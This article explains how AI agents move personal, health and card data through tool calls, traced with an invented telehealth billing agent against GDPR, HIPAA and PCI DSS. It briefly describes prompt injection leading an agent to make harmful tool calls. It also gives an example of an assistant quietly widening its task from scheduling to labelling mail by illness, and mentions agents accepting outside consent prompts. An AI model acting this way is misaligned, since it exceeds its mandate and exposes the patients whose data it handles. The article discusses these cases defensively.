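# AI agents and regulated data: tracing tool calls against privacy, payment-card and health-data rules

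## How an AI agent moves data, and which rules can apply

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling other programs. Organisations already use agents for research, coding and customer service, and this work requires access to customer files, mailboxes and databases. The law protects much of the data they contain. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance where data goes, so anyone who can read the code can trace its route. With an agent, the route depends on the model's output at each step and can change between runs. The organisation remains responsible for the data in both cases.

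### What makes software an agent

A language model on its own produces only text. It can suggest steps, but the user has to carry out each one, as Granados describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to databases, memory, operating systems and other programs. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls this scaffolding and notes that the same model can be more or less agentic depending on the tools around it. The ICO doesn't count chatbots without outside tools as agents, though it has seen them labelled "AI agents" too. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, defines agents similarly and says that, besides writing, they can send information, run code, execute contracts and control devices.

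An AI agent moves data through tool calls, which are requests it sends to another program or service. Each request carries data in its arguments, the values that tell the program what to do. For a search tool, the argument is the search phrase; for a refund, the arguments might be a charge number and an amount. Agents now reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting to outside tools and data sources. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 because, as it argued in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom connection. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released its current version in July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. That figure includes automated rebuilds, so it doesn't measure the number of agents,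 but connecting an agent to an outside service has clearly become routine.

The AEPD published a separate guide for users of agents on 27 October 2026. Hennis reports in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (2026) that the guide starts from the difference between answering and acting, since an agent that acts by mistake may send an email or share a file rather than just write a wrong sentence. Before delegating a task, users should ask, among other things, what the agent can see, what it can remember and where it sends data, which takes some work to establish for an agent with several tools.

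### One billing request, step by step

In this invented example, a US telehealth company treats patients by video, mostly in the United States but some in Spain, and has no office in Europe. Its billing agent consists of a language model hosted by an outside provider, a patient-record lookup, a payment service, email, web search and a long-term memory. A patient in Seville writes that the company has charged her twice for a dermatology appointment. To help, she includes her full card number in the message.

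*How tool use works* describes how Anthropic's models call tools, and other providers' interfaces work in much the same way. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The company's application, not the model, runs the tool and then sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's output and the tool's result. For the patient in Seville, the exchange might go as follows.

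1. The application sends the provider its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the patient's message. The model outputs a call to the patient-record lookup.
2. The application fetches the record and sends it to the provider together with everything from step 1. The model outputs a call for her recent charges.
3. The application adds the list of charges. The model outputs a web search on how long her bank takes to show a refund, which the provider's own servers carry out, and then a call for the refund.
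4. The payment service issues the refund and the application adds the confirmation. The model outputs an email to the patient.
5. The application sends the email and reports that it has gone. The model outputs a note for long-term memory.
6. The application stores the note and reports that too. The model outputs a closing message, and the loop ends.

Each step is one request to the provider, and each request repeats the content of the earlier ones. If an application runs *n* tool calls one after another, the result of the *i*-th call goes to the provider *n* − *i* + 1 times, unless the developer trims the conversation. Here the application runs five calls, so the patient's record, returned by the first call, goes out five times, and the card number, which was in her first message, goes out six times.

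When the provider runs a web search on its own servers, the search has usually finished before the application receives any record of it, so the company's software cannot read the query first. A company that wants to check queries before they are sent has to supply its own search tool.

| Component | Job in the example | Data it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Chooses the steps and writes the text | Everything: the message with the card number, the patient's record, the charges, the search results, the email, the memory note |
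| Patient-record lookup | Returns the patient's file | Her name or patient number, the appointment date |
| Payment service | Lists charges and issues the refund | Her customer reference, the charge number, the amount |
| Email | Sends the confirmation | Her name and address, and a text that mentions the appointment and the refund |
| Web search | Finds the bank's refund times | The search phrase, with the bank's name and whatever else the model puts in it |
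| Long-term memory | Keeps a note for next time | Her preferred language, the double charge, the dermatology appointment |

### Memory and logs

After the email, the patient's data remains in several places. The AEPD distinguishes the working memory an agent needs for its tasks from the logs people need to manage it. Short-term working memory holds the interactions of the current run. Long-term memory keeps information across conversations, such as a user profile or an account of how an earlier case went. A language model has neither by itself, so developers have to add them as files, databases or searchable document stores.

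In the example, the memory note is useful because it lets the agent write in Spanish next time, but it is also health data in a store that nobody designed for health records. How far the note can spread depends on how the agent's memory is organized. The AEPD describes a range of layouts, from a single repository that holds the data of every task, from which the agent picks what it will use, to separate stores for each purpose, case and user. With a single repository, the agent could retrieve the note about the patient in Seville while working on somebody else's bill.

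Logs record what each component did and usually some of the data it handled. An organisation can't audit an agent without them, but they are also a second archive of sensitive material. The AEPD warns that when several activities share one component, typically the model, its logs collect prompts about people from all of those activities, and the possible harm grows if an outside company keeps the logs. Caching can create another copy. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, servers now attach a cache lifetime to the material an agent reads through them, so that the agent's software can keep a copy instead of fetching it again.

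### What a map of inputs and outputs leaves out

A data flow map records which data goes from where to where, for what purpose and under whose responsibility. If the telehealth company mapped only what comes in and what goes out, its map would have two entries, the patient's message and the email to her. But the run above involved six requests to the model provider and six tool calls, not counting the logs.

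The AEPD describes calls to tools and services on the internet as "de facto partial outputs". Each call sends data out of the organisation, but users, and even the organisation itself, may not notice because the calls are neither the end result nor addressed to the user. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) make the same point in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of research on agents and privacy. They explain that an organisation could enforce privacy for a chatbot in one place, by filtering the final answer, whereas an agent passes sensitive data through database queries, the rows they return, the arguments of tool calls and its own notes before there is an answer to filter. They add that agents often hold broader permissions than any one task requires, so a single misdirected step can reach more.

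A human billing clerk could open the same record, use the same payment service and send the same email. The AEPD advises organisations to begin with this kind of comparison, imagining that an office assistant or an outside agency did the work, because the questions about purpose and necessity stay the same. It adds that an agent may expose less, for example where websites can no longer build a profile of the employee who visits them. The comparison seems right as a test of purpose, but it is a poor guide to how many copies are made, because a clerk can read a file without sending it to another company, while the agent sends it to one five times.

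A useful map therefore needs an entry for each movement of data, and the AEPD expects controllers to document the flows for each system, including the third parties involved and their roles. A map drawn from one observed run may not fit the next, because a slightly different output or a delayed reply can lead the agent to take different steps. Monitoring may also record too little. MCP now puts the tool's name in the header of each request, so that a gateway (a checkpoint through which an organisation routes its traffic) can sort requests without opening them. A gateway that logs only headers records which tools the agent called, but not the data it sent them.

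### Three sets of rules

The ICO concluded from its early work on agents that their design, including which data and tools they can reach, affects how data protection law applies. Design also affects how health and payment rules apply, and the telehealth company has to consider all three.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), or GDPR, protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Special category data, including health data, gets extra protection. The regulation binds controllers, which decide why and how to process data, and processors, which process it on a controller's behalf. It also applies to organisations with no establishment in the Union if they offer goods or services to people there, whether or not those people pay, or monitor their behaviour there. The telehealth company therefore falls under it as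 the controller of its Spanish patients' data. National authorities enforce the regulation and can impose fines. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about agents. In October, EU governments agreed a position on amending the regulation, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

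In the United States, whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies depends on who holds the data. HIPAA covers protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information held by covered entities or their contractors. *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, from the federal health department (HHS), lists the covered entities as health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and health care providers that send certain standard transactions electronically. These transactions include enrolling someone in a health plan and checking eligibility, according to the University of Arizona's *Health Care Providers & Covered Entities*. A telehealth company that took only card payments might therefore fall outside HIPAA. The invented company also bills American insurers electronically, so it is a covered entity, and the record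 of the patient in Seville is PHI even though she lives in Spain. A contractor that handles PHI for the company is a business associate. It must sign an agreement about the data and is directly liable for complying with parts of the rules. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rules.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is written by a council that the major card brands founded. It binds a business through contracts with its bank and the card brands, rather than by statute, and they can impose charges or stop the business from taking cards. It applies to organisations that store, process or transmit cardholder data, meaning the card number and the details stored or sent with it, such as the holder's name and the expiry date. It also covers systems that could affect the security of that data. The telehealth company accepted the standard when it arranged to take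 card payments, and the standard applies wherever the patient lives.

All three sets of rules apply to the message from Seville. A card number next to a complaint about a dermatology bill is cardholder data, personal data and PHI, and each of the six requests to the model provider sends this data again. If the same message had come from Ohio, the GDPR would not apply, but the payment-card and health-data rules still would.

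### What documents, experiments and deployed systems can establish

Legal texts and regulators' guidance establish what an organisation must do, but they differ in weight. The GDPR is binding law, while the ICO presents its work on agents as early thinking and expressly not as guidance. The AEPD does not assess whether any particular use of an agent complies. Technical documents establish how a system should behave, and a reader can deduce a good deal from them, including the five trips the patient's record makes. No specification shows how often a model puts more into a search phrase than the task needs.

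Researchers can measure leaks in controlled experiments by giving agents tasks that involve private data and counting how much of it ends up where it shouldn't. They can then run the same agent with a safeguard in place to see whether the count falls. But Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent under a single privacy policy across all the places where it handles data, so a leak rate from one experiment covers only part of the agent's data handling, under conditions the experiment's designers chose.

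Evidence about deployed systems comes from audits, surveys, incident reports and regulators' files covering organisations with real patients and customers. For instance, the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on the Irish regulator's supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. Regulators' files can prove that a failure happens in practice, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because they cover only the companies the regulator dealt with and omit leaks that nobody noticed.

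## GDPR: giving each tool call a role, a purpose and a record

The telehealth company's billing agent made six tool calls to settle one complaint from Seville, and under the GDPR the company has to account for each of them. It needs to know who received the data and in what capacity, what the data was for, and where to find the evidence if the patient or a regulator asks. The AEPD's February 2026 guide addresses these questions and treats an agent as a means of carrying out an activity, never as a purpose in itself. The company therefore starts from the activity, answering billing complaints, and looks at what changes when an agent does part of the work.

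### Who receives the data, and in what capacity

A processor works on the controller's documented instructions and under a written contract. Keivan Navaie points out in *From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece for developers, that the same company can be a controller at one step of an agent's run and a processor at the next. Its role depends on what it does with the data, whatever the contract calls it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national authorities, also advises organisations to analyse roles case by case. That advice appears in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft about training data.

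The AEPD also uses its comparison with an office assistant or an outside agency to assign roles. The controller asks who would hold each role if, for example, a travel agency booked an employee's trip instead of an AI agent, and then accounts for any extra processing the digital components introduce.

If an agent runs entirely on the company's own machines, no other party needs a role under the GDPR. Most agents call outside services, though, for example to look up opening hours or exchange rates. Such a service has no GDPR role if the request contains no personal data and the agent's software has removed the identifiers, cookies and history that could tie it to a particular user. But a service that links requests to a user can be a processor even when the request itself contains no personal data, as when a translation service keeps the user's history as context for later requests.

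A service that receives personal data and stores, translates or analyses it for the controller is also a processor. Recipients that use the data for their own purposes are controllers. In the AEPD's example, a clinic's agent automatically sends the cost of a patient's treatment to the insurer. The clinic and the insurer are both controllers, as they would be if a clerk sent it. Likewise, an employer and the car-hire firm it uses are both controllers when an agent collects an employee's billing details from the firm.

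A company can also buy the whole agent as a service. The provider is then a processor, like the travel agency, and the controller has to keep track of the sub-processors, the other companies that do some of the provider's work.

A provider classified as a processor counts as a controller under the GDPR for any use whose purpose it decides itself, such as retraining its model. An outside service may also ask for consent through its own interface, and an agent that clicks "accept" could create a relationship nobody at the company knows about. The AEPD accepts that the data use may be lawful in either case, but it wants controllers to stop agents from giving consent without some check.

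### The billing agent's six components

Applied to the billing agent, these cases give the following results for the patient's data.

| Component | Role of the outside body | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Processor: it works on her data on the company's instructions | The provider uses her data for its own ends, such as training |
| Patient-record lookup | None, if the company runs the database itself | A software firm hosts the records and becomes a processor |
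| Payment service | Processor for the refund, controller for its own fraud checks and legal records | Contract terms that give the service more, or less, freedom |
| Email | Processor: it sends and stores the company's mail | The provider scans the mail for its own purposes |
| Web search | None for the search company, if the phrase reveals nothing about her | The model puts her name or other details in the phrase |
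| Long-term memory | None, if the company runs the store itself | A vendor hosts the store and becomes a processor |

The payment service is hard to classify as a processor or a controller. In a similar example, a travel agent that takes payments, Navaie classes the payment gateway as a processor. That fits an instruction to refund a particular charge. But payment firms also check transactions for fraud and keep records that financial law requires, and the telehealth company has no say in either. The payment firm is a controller for those uses, by the same reasoning that makes the insurer one. The company needs a processor contract for the refund, and it has to tell patients that the payment firm also uses their data for its own purposes.

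A web search company's role depends on the query the model writes. A query containing only a bank's name and "refund time" gives the search company no information about the patient. The model provider, however, runs the search while serving a request that also contains her record, so it can connect the query to her and handles it as the company's processor. If the model had added her name and "dermatology", the search company would have received health data, and the company would have needed terms covering that, probably through the provider. The same tool can therefore have different roles in different calls, so a list that gives each tool one role will sometimes be wrong.

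The GDPR still applies to the two components that involve no outside organisation, the lookup and the memory. The company needs no contract for them, but it must justify the personal data they retrieve and keep.

### Purpose and necessity

If the agent does what staff used to do, with the same data and the same services, the company needs no new legal basis, but any additional processing needs one. For special category data, the company must also meet one of the conditions that lift the GDPR's general ban on processing it.

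The memory note is the most likely addition here. A clerk who refunds a double charge doesn't usually file a note about the patient's skin appointment for use in later cases. The AEPD discusses almost the same situation, a customer-service agent that stores past complaints to give better answers. It tells controllers to consider whether the memory needs past customers' personal data at all, and what entitles them to use one customer's data while handling another's case. The telehealth company could probably defend a note that the patient prefers Spanish, but a note about the dermatology appointment wouldn't help with future billing.

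The lookup raises the question of necessity. The AEPD observes that an organisation checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. Similarly, the billing agent's lookup could return the whole patient file or only the appointment date and the number of charges. Returning only those fields helps more with an agent than with a clerk, because it keeps the rest of the file out of all five requests that would have carried it to the model provider.

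The data an agent needs can also differ between steps of one task. In an automatic email reply, the grammar check does not need the recipient's name, while the sending step needs the name but no analysis of the text. *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, proposes that organisations assess every field an agent can reach before they deploy it. A purchasing agent, for instance, may need only a supplier's risk score, not its litigation files.

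Narrow access can make agents less useful, according to some people who work with them. *Data protection and privacy risks*, the compliance chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report, records their view that agents perform better and give more personal results when they have more context. Others told the regulator that users should choose in advance what an agent can access and grant it more access as it proves reliable. The ICO is stricter than the first group and says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

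### The record, the notices and the contracts

The GDPR requires a record of processing activities, a catalogue of what an organisation does with personal data. Each entry describes a kind of processing, so all billing complaints share one entry. When an agent replaces earlier methods, the AEPD expects the controller to check whether the record still has the correct categories of data, recipients, transfers abroad, retention periods and description of security measures.

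Before the telehealth company used the agent, its entry might have listed patients' contact details and charges, with the payment service and the email host as recipients. Now the company has to add the model provider and, depending on the design, a search company and a memory vendor. It also has to add health data unless it narrows the lookup and filters what patients write. The GDPR sets only the minimum content of the record, so the company can also note which agent and tools serve each activity. The law firm Linklaters says in *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* that without this kind of governance an organisation may lose sight of who processes personal data, for what purpose and on what legal basis.

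The record cannot show what happened to the Seville patient's data on a particular afternoon. The company needs a trace for that, a log that follows her data through one run. The AEPD asks for traceability over the whole life of the data: where it came from, who changed it and when, where it went next and for what purpose. Navaie lists what a trace should hold for each step.

- the tool and the fields that went to it
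- the purpose and the legal basis
- the region, and the legal mechanism for any transfer abroad
- the decision to allow or block the call, and the outcome

With such a trace, the company could tell the patient which companies had received her data. The trace would need to record only the names of the fields each company received, not their contents. The AEPD similarly advises controllers to log only the essentials and to replace people's names with codes.

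The controller must also update its privacy notices. It must identify any new recipients the agent brings in, to the people whose data it processes and to the staff who use the agent. It must also give any new storage periods, or the criteria for setting them, and mention any automated decisions with significant effects. If it wants to use existing data for a new purpose, it must tell people before it starts. The ICO warns of "invisible processing", in which people cannot exercise their rights because they don't know that anyone holds their data. A notice to patients can name the model provider, but it cannot describe the route each complaint takes, which may differ from run to run.

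Contracts are the least stable of the three documents. The AEPD notes that online services often use terms that don't fit local law, change them unilaterally, and withdraw functions or switch versions without notice. It therefore tells controllers to review terms when they design the system and throughout its life. Where the stakes for individuals are high, it tells them to consider tests and incidents at other organisations as well. It also suggests that an agent could help by monitoring suppliers' terms for changes. Navaie, in an article for the IAPP, asks for contracts that require processors to log each call and to delete data on request through a programming interface. He also wants suppliers to announce each new sub-processor as it is added, instead of in a quarterly email.

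### Catalogues, allowlists and roles that change during a run

A controller can't write a contract with a service it doesn't know about, so the AEPD recommends a catalogue of the services an agent may use, with their versions, their reliability and the settings they suit. The catalogue can work as an allowlist, so that the agent's software refuses calls to anything outside it, including the non-existent services that language models sometimes invent. The AEPD also wants the catalogue to include internal services, such as document stores and tools that can see an employee's screen, and wants a shorter list for each activity. For example, an agent that answers questions about regulations needs no web access if the organisation already holds an up-to-date collection of them.

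Navaie would put a software gate in front of such a list. His registry records what each tool does, which fields it receives, where it operates, how long it keeps data and how people can exercise their rights there. When the agent proposes a call, the gate takes these steps:

1. It looks for a rule that covers this purpose and this destination. If there is none, it blocks the call.
2. It checks that the rule permits the region. If not, it blocks the call.
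3. It compares the fields in the call with those that the rule allows or marks for removal. If it finds any others, it blocks the call.
4. It removes the marked fields, lets the rest through and logs what it did.

Suppose the billing agent's refund rule allows the customer reference, charge number and amount, and marks the appointment type for removal. If a refund request listed the appointment type as dermatology, the gate would remove that field and send the rest. It would block a request that included the patient's home address. The gate works on named fields, so it would not detect the same address inside a free-text comment.

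Because roles can change from call to call, Navaie's article for the IAPP also proposes a live map of controllers and processors. For each call, it would look up the service's role, link that role to the relevant contract terms and record the result. For the payment service, it would return "processor" for a refund and "controller" for a request that triggers the service's own fraud screening.

This helps keep the trace accurate, but the software only looks up a legal judgement that somebody has already made for that combination of tool, operation and purpose. Navaie advises writing the rule for resolving roles into the contract and then testing that the code follows it. If the supplier changes its terms and nobody updates the registry, the log will keep recording the old role, and its entries will still look precise.

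The gate also delays every call, stops work if it fails closed, and misses violations if it fails open. Navaie recommends running it first in a mode that only logs its decisions, then on a small share of the traffic, before letting it block calls. An allowlist does nothing about agents that bypass it. The ICO describes staff who experiment with agents, or create one for a single task and then delete it, and who may process personal data in ways the organisation's data protection officer never sees.

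Guidance of this kind shows what regulators expect, but not whether the measures work. A controller who ignored the AEPD's advice on allowlists would have to justify that after an incident. The AEPD calls its guide an introductory study, however, and gives no figures for how many stray calls an allowlist prevents. Navaie names the quantities a team should measure, including how often the gate blocks the wrong calls, but he argues for a design and does not report a trial.

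### Does the GDPR fit? The case of an unplanned tool

Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the GDPR suits software that chooses its own steps. A variation on the billing example helps show where they differ. The patient attaches a scan of her bank statement in a format that none of the agent's tools can open. The company lets the agent connect to any tool in a public directory. The model outputs a call to a free document converter, and the application sends the converter the statement, which shows her rent and her pharmacy as well as the two charges. The converter isn't mentioned in any contract, notice or record.

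Under the AEPD's approach, the company should imagine that a clerk had uploaded the statement to the same website. The converter is either a processor without a contract or, if its terms let it keep files for its own use, a controller that has received the data without a clear legal basis. The company is responsible in both cases, and the GDPR needs no special rule for agents to reach that result. The comparison with a clerk is less useful for prevention. A company can train a clerk and expect similar conduct the next day, but the AEPD accepts that the same input can lead an agent to very different sequences of actions, which weakens any check made before deployment. An allowlist would have stopped the call, but the scan would have stayed unread until a member of staff opened it.

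*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper that responds in part to the UK regulator, argues that an agent's purpose can't outgrow its instructions and tools, so when an agent reaches too much personal data, a developer has failed to restrict it. This seems right for the converter, since the company opened the directory, but it goes too far as a general claim. Permissions determine which services an agent can reach, but an approved search tool will accept a patient's name as readily as a bank's.

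The ICO, which applies the UK's version of the GDPR, sees more difficulties. It lists the division of roles along the supply chain among the new risks, and it says that opaque or unplanned tool calls could make it much harder to know what data a system uses. It offers no quick way to classify the converter, but it is clear that the companies that build and deploy agents answer for the call. Although they may not fully control an agent's behaviour, they do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. Ana Beduschi, a law professor, reaches a similar view in a study summarised in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*. She holds that agents are tools and never controllers, that the GDPR is still the right baseline, and that as agents gain autonomy, oversight should move from approving single steps to monitoring the whole system,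 with the power to stop it.

The UK position is still developing. Ten months after the report, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) applied existing law to agents in advertising and listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November, covered logging and who counts as controller, and will feed into a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Its 30 questions ask about tamper-evident logs and identifiers for agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The regulator has been clear about responsibility. Richard Nevinson said in October, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

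Mark Fenwick, Paulius Jurcys and Timo Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, doubt that the law can continue unchanged. They explain why in an earlier version, *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (National Law Review, 2026). The GDPR, they argue, assumes a controller who decides in advance what data to collect, how to use it and when to delete it, and who can explain this to people at the time of collection. An agent with an open-ended goal works out its steps during the run, so the controller can't know them beforehand, and any purpose the controller declares risks becoming a legal fiction. The agent also can't stop halfway for the assessment under Article 6(4), in which a controller judges whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose of collection. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt make a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act in *Regulating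 AI Agents* (2026), which they say assumes stable systems and clearly divided roles.

The converter example doesn't support this. The company could not have predicted the call, but its purpose was still to settle a billing complaint. The recipient was new. Data protection law requires a controller to keep a clerk's steps within a purpose and to control who receives the data, but it has never required the controller to foresee each step. The claim that an agent cannot pause is also too strong. When the company's own application runs a tool, it can hold the call until a person approves it, and the model produces nothing further in the meantime. The claim is true of tools that the model provider runs on its own servers, such as the web search.

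Fenwick and his co-authors have a better case where the purpose itself changes. Their example is an agent that counts steps from a fitness tracker and later infers burnout or a heart condition. Navaie, who thinks the GDPR's principles still work, describes a similar case for the IAPP. A user asks an assistant to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The assistant finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes, then labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help with sorting later. It has moved from scheduling to classifying health data, and the user's request supplies no legal condition for that. The link between the reason for collecting data and its later use also loosens as an agent's memory grows, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), which finds current legal frameworks poorly equipped for this.

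The National Law Review article reports a reply from defenders of the present law, that the controller can declare a broad operational objective at the outset. But the ICO lists among the risks purposes that organisations set too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do, so a company that took this route would face a different compliance problem.

Navaie, again writing for the IAPP, proposes a "purpose lock" instead. The platform stores the agent's goal in a form people can inspect. When the agent proposes to widen that goal, the platform checks the legal basis and blocks the change, asks for fresh consent or passes the question to a person. This should work when the agent's plan states the wider aim. In the scheduling example, though, the plan might have contained only the step "add label", and a reviewer would have had to read the label itself to see that the assistant had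 begun sorting mail by illness.

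## Payment-card data: keeping card numbers away from the agent

The payment-card rules depend mainly on where the patient's card number goes, whereas much under the GDPR depends on why the telehealth company uses her data. Any system that the number reaches, or that could expose it, comes under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. The Council has confirmed that using AI removes none of the requirements. Meeting them for an agent's model, memory and logs would be a lot of work, so it is simplest to have the agent do its job without ever receiving the number.

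### How one card number widens the scope

Scope means the systems, people and processes that the requirements cover. Its core is the cardholder data environment, which includes everything that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data and everything with unrestricted connections to those systems. A component outside that environment, such as a login server, is still in scope if it could affect the security of the data. The full card number determines whether PCI DSS applies, so a cardholder's name or expiry date needs protection under the standard only when it accompanies the number or is in the same environment.

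The patient in Seville typed her card number into a chat box that the company built for billing questions. The application behind the chat box received the number and sent it on, so it is in scope for PCI DSS. The model provider received the number six times. Because it did so on the company's behalf, PCI DSS calls it a third-party service provider. The compliance guide from jPOS, an open-source payment software project, now covers this classification. Any log that keeps the whole conversation is a store of cardholder data, whoever runs it. The long-term memory also becomes a store of cardholder data if the model copies the number into its note.

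Systems connected to the application can also come into scope. If the application can connect freely to the patient-record database, the database is in scope even though it has never held a card number. Companies limit this spread through segmentation, which means dividing a network so that its parts cannot freely reach each other. PCI DSS recommends segmentation but doesn't require it, though a company without it must treat its entire network as in scope. A component is out of scope only if it could not affect the cardholder data environment even after an attacker had taken it over. An agent will often fail that test because it reads text written by strangers. In an attack known as prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a message or web page can lead the model to output a harmful tool call, without the attacker having to break into anything first.

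The company remains responsible when it uses an outside provider. It must have suitable agreements with its service providers, establish who meets which requirement, and check the providers' compliance status at least once a year. PCI DSS does not require every provider to be compliant. But if the model provider stores conversations that contain card numbers, the company can count those copies as protected only if the provider shows that it protects them.

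The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* lists a new passage on card data that arrives through a channel not intended for it, which is what happened with the Seville message. The company can either bring the chat into its cardholder data environment and secure it accordingly, or securely delete the number and take measures to keep card data out of the chat in future. With an agent, the company has to find the copies in the application, the logs, the memory and the provider's systems to delete the number. The agent may have finished its run before anyone notices the number, so the company needs to catch it before the first request goes out.

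### The requirements that bear on agents

PCI DSS has twelve principal requirements, and five of them matter most here.

**Stored data (Requirement 3).** A company must make the card number unreadable wherever it stores it. It can encrypt the number, cut out part of it, replace it with a token, or keep only a keyed hash, which is a code computed from the number with a secret key. The rule also covers backups, audit logs and troubleshooting logs. Encrypting a server's whole disk isn't enough, because the system decrypts the data automatically for anyone who has logged in. A company therefore can't keep plain copies of an agent's prompts if they contain card numbers. There is also no good reason to put a number in the agent's long-term memory, because the model couldn't use an unreadable number and the company may not keep a readable one. Under a separate rule, staff reviewing a transcript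 should see at most the last four digits and the leading digits that identify the bank, unless their job requires more.

**Transmission (Requirement 4).** The company must encrypt card numbers that cross open, public networks. A properly configured encrypted connection to the model provider meets this requirement, but the provider still decrypts the message because the model needs the text.

**Access (Requirement 7).** A software account should have only the privileges the software needs, on only the systems it needs. The company must review those privileges periodically and deny access by default. An attacker who takes over an account gets all of its access, so the billing agent's payment key should only be able to list one patient's charges and issue a refund. A key that could also export the customer list would expose much more.

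**Logging (Requirement 10).** The company must log and monitor all access to cardholder data and to the systems in scope. The PCI Security Standards Council advises that, where possible, an AI system's logs should also let an auditor check the prompts and the reasoning behind an output. Logging the patient's full message would store a readable card number, which Requirement 3 forbids, so the company should remove the number first. jPOS recommends recording the time, tool, outcome and cleaned parameters of each call.

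**Policy and incidents (Requirement 12).** Open Security Architecture's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard v4.0.1* lists risk analysis, confirmation of scope, oversight of service providers and incident response under this requirement. At least once a year, the company must identify every location and flow of account data, which amounts to making the data flow map. Since an agent's route can change between runs, restricting where card numbers can go is better than relying on an annual map.

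### The Council's AI principles

The PCI Security Standards Council has published principles for AI systems in payment environments, sorted by how strongly it words them.

- **Must:** AI systems must comply with whichever of the Council's standards apply.
- **Should not:** Companies should not trust AI systems with high-impact secrets or unprotected sensitive data, or give them access they don't need. AI systems should not generate passwords or cryptographic keys, take on roles that require formal responsibility, such as management approval, or run the whole process of creating and deploying software without a human involved.
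- **Should:** An AI system should see account data only when the data has suitable protection. A company should log the system's actions and make a named person responsible for them, test the system before and during use, and be able to switch it off easily. It should also filter inputs and outputs, separate one user's data from another's, give the system its own limited credentials, and treat it as a possible malicious insider when analysing threats.
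- **May:** AI systems may work with protected payment data, such as tokens, and talk to customers. They may supply input to an approval decision and act once a person has approved. They may also summarise logs, draft content and, during an attack, take defensive steps such as isolating a machine without waiting for approval.

Limited credentials and the malicious-insider exercise work together. If the billing agent shared a staff member's login, the company could not tell their refunds apart in the log, and cutting off the agent would lock out the employee. Giving the agent its own credentials lets the company trace its actions and revoke only its access. The exercise assumes the agent has turned against the company, perhaps because of an instruction in a patient's message. Staff work out which charges it could refund, what it could put in an email, and how quickly they could stop it. The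 exercise applies whether or not a model can have bad intentions, since the damage would be the same.

### Human approval and the 2026 supplement

In a press release of 8 October 2026, the Council announced an information supplement, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. It covers both the use of AI in payment environments and the defence of ordinary systems against attacks that use AI (Malone, 2026, *Just Published*). *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two ways to supervise an agent. A person can approve each task, or the agent can carry out authorised actions under monitoring. A company that chooses monitoring should define the permitted actions, the cases that still need approval, the events that trigger a shutdown and the procedure for reversing changes. If an agent has access to readable cardholder data, the Council calls for explicit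 human approval of any action involving that data.

This advice would be hard to apply to the billing agent. Once the card number is in the conversation, it goes out with every request to the model provider, so on a strict reading a person would have to approve every step of a routine refund. The agent would then save the company little work, and reviewers who approve hundreds of similar steps may stop reading them. The Council warns that people who trust AI output too much overlook mistakes. The advice is most useful as a reason to keep readable card numbers away from the agent, because it would then no longer call for approval.

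The Council also advises against combining access to sensitive data, communication with the outside world and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. The billing agent combines all three, since it reads patient records, sends emails and searches the web, and takes messages from anyone who writes in. If a workflow needs all three, the Council recommends dividing it among agents with different permissions. One agent could read the patient's message and pass on only a charge number and a reason code, and a second could issue refunds without seeing the message. An injected instruction could then reach the refund agent only if it fit into a charge number or a reason code.

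None of this advice is binding, and the principles' single "must" repeats a duty that companies already had. According to the Council's press release, carried in IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026), the new guidance is not mandatory and the standard takes precedence wherever the two differ. Under PCI DSS itself, supplements do not replace or extend the standard's requirements. The telehealth company would therefore breach the standard by giving its agent more access than it needs, because Requirement 7 already covers the agent's account, but not merely by letting the agent issue refunds without human approval.

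### Tokens, single-use numbers and truncated numbers

A payment token is a substitute value for a card number. The payment service keeps the real number and matches the token to it when a payment comes through. A system that holds only tokens holds no cardholder data, so the rules on storing and transmitting card numbers do not apply to it. The payment service stays in scope, as does any system that could make it reveal a card number.

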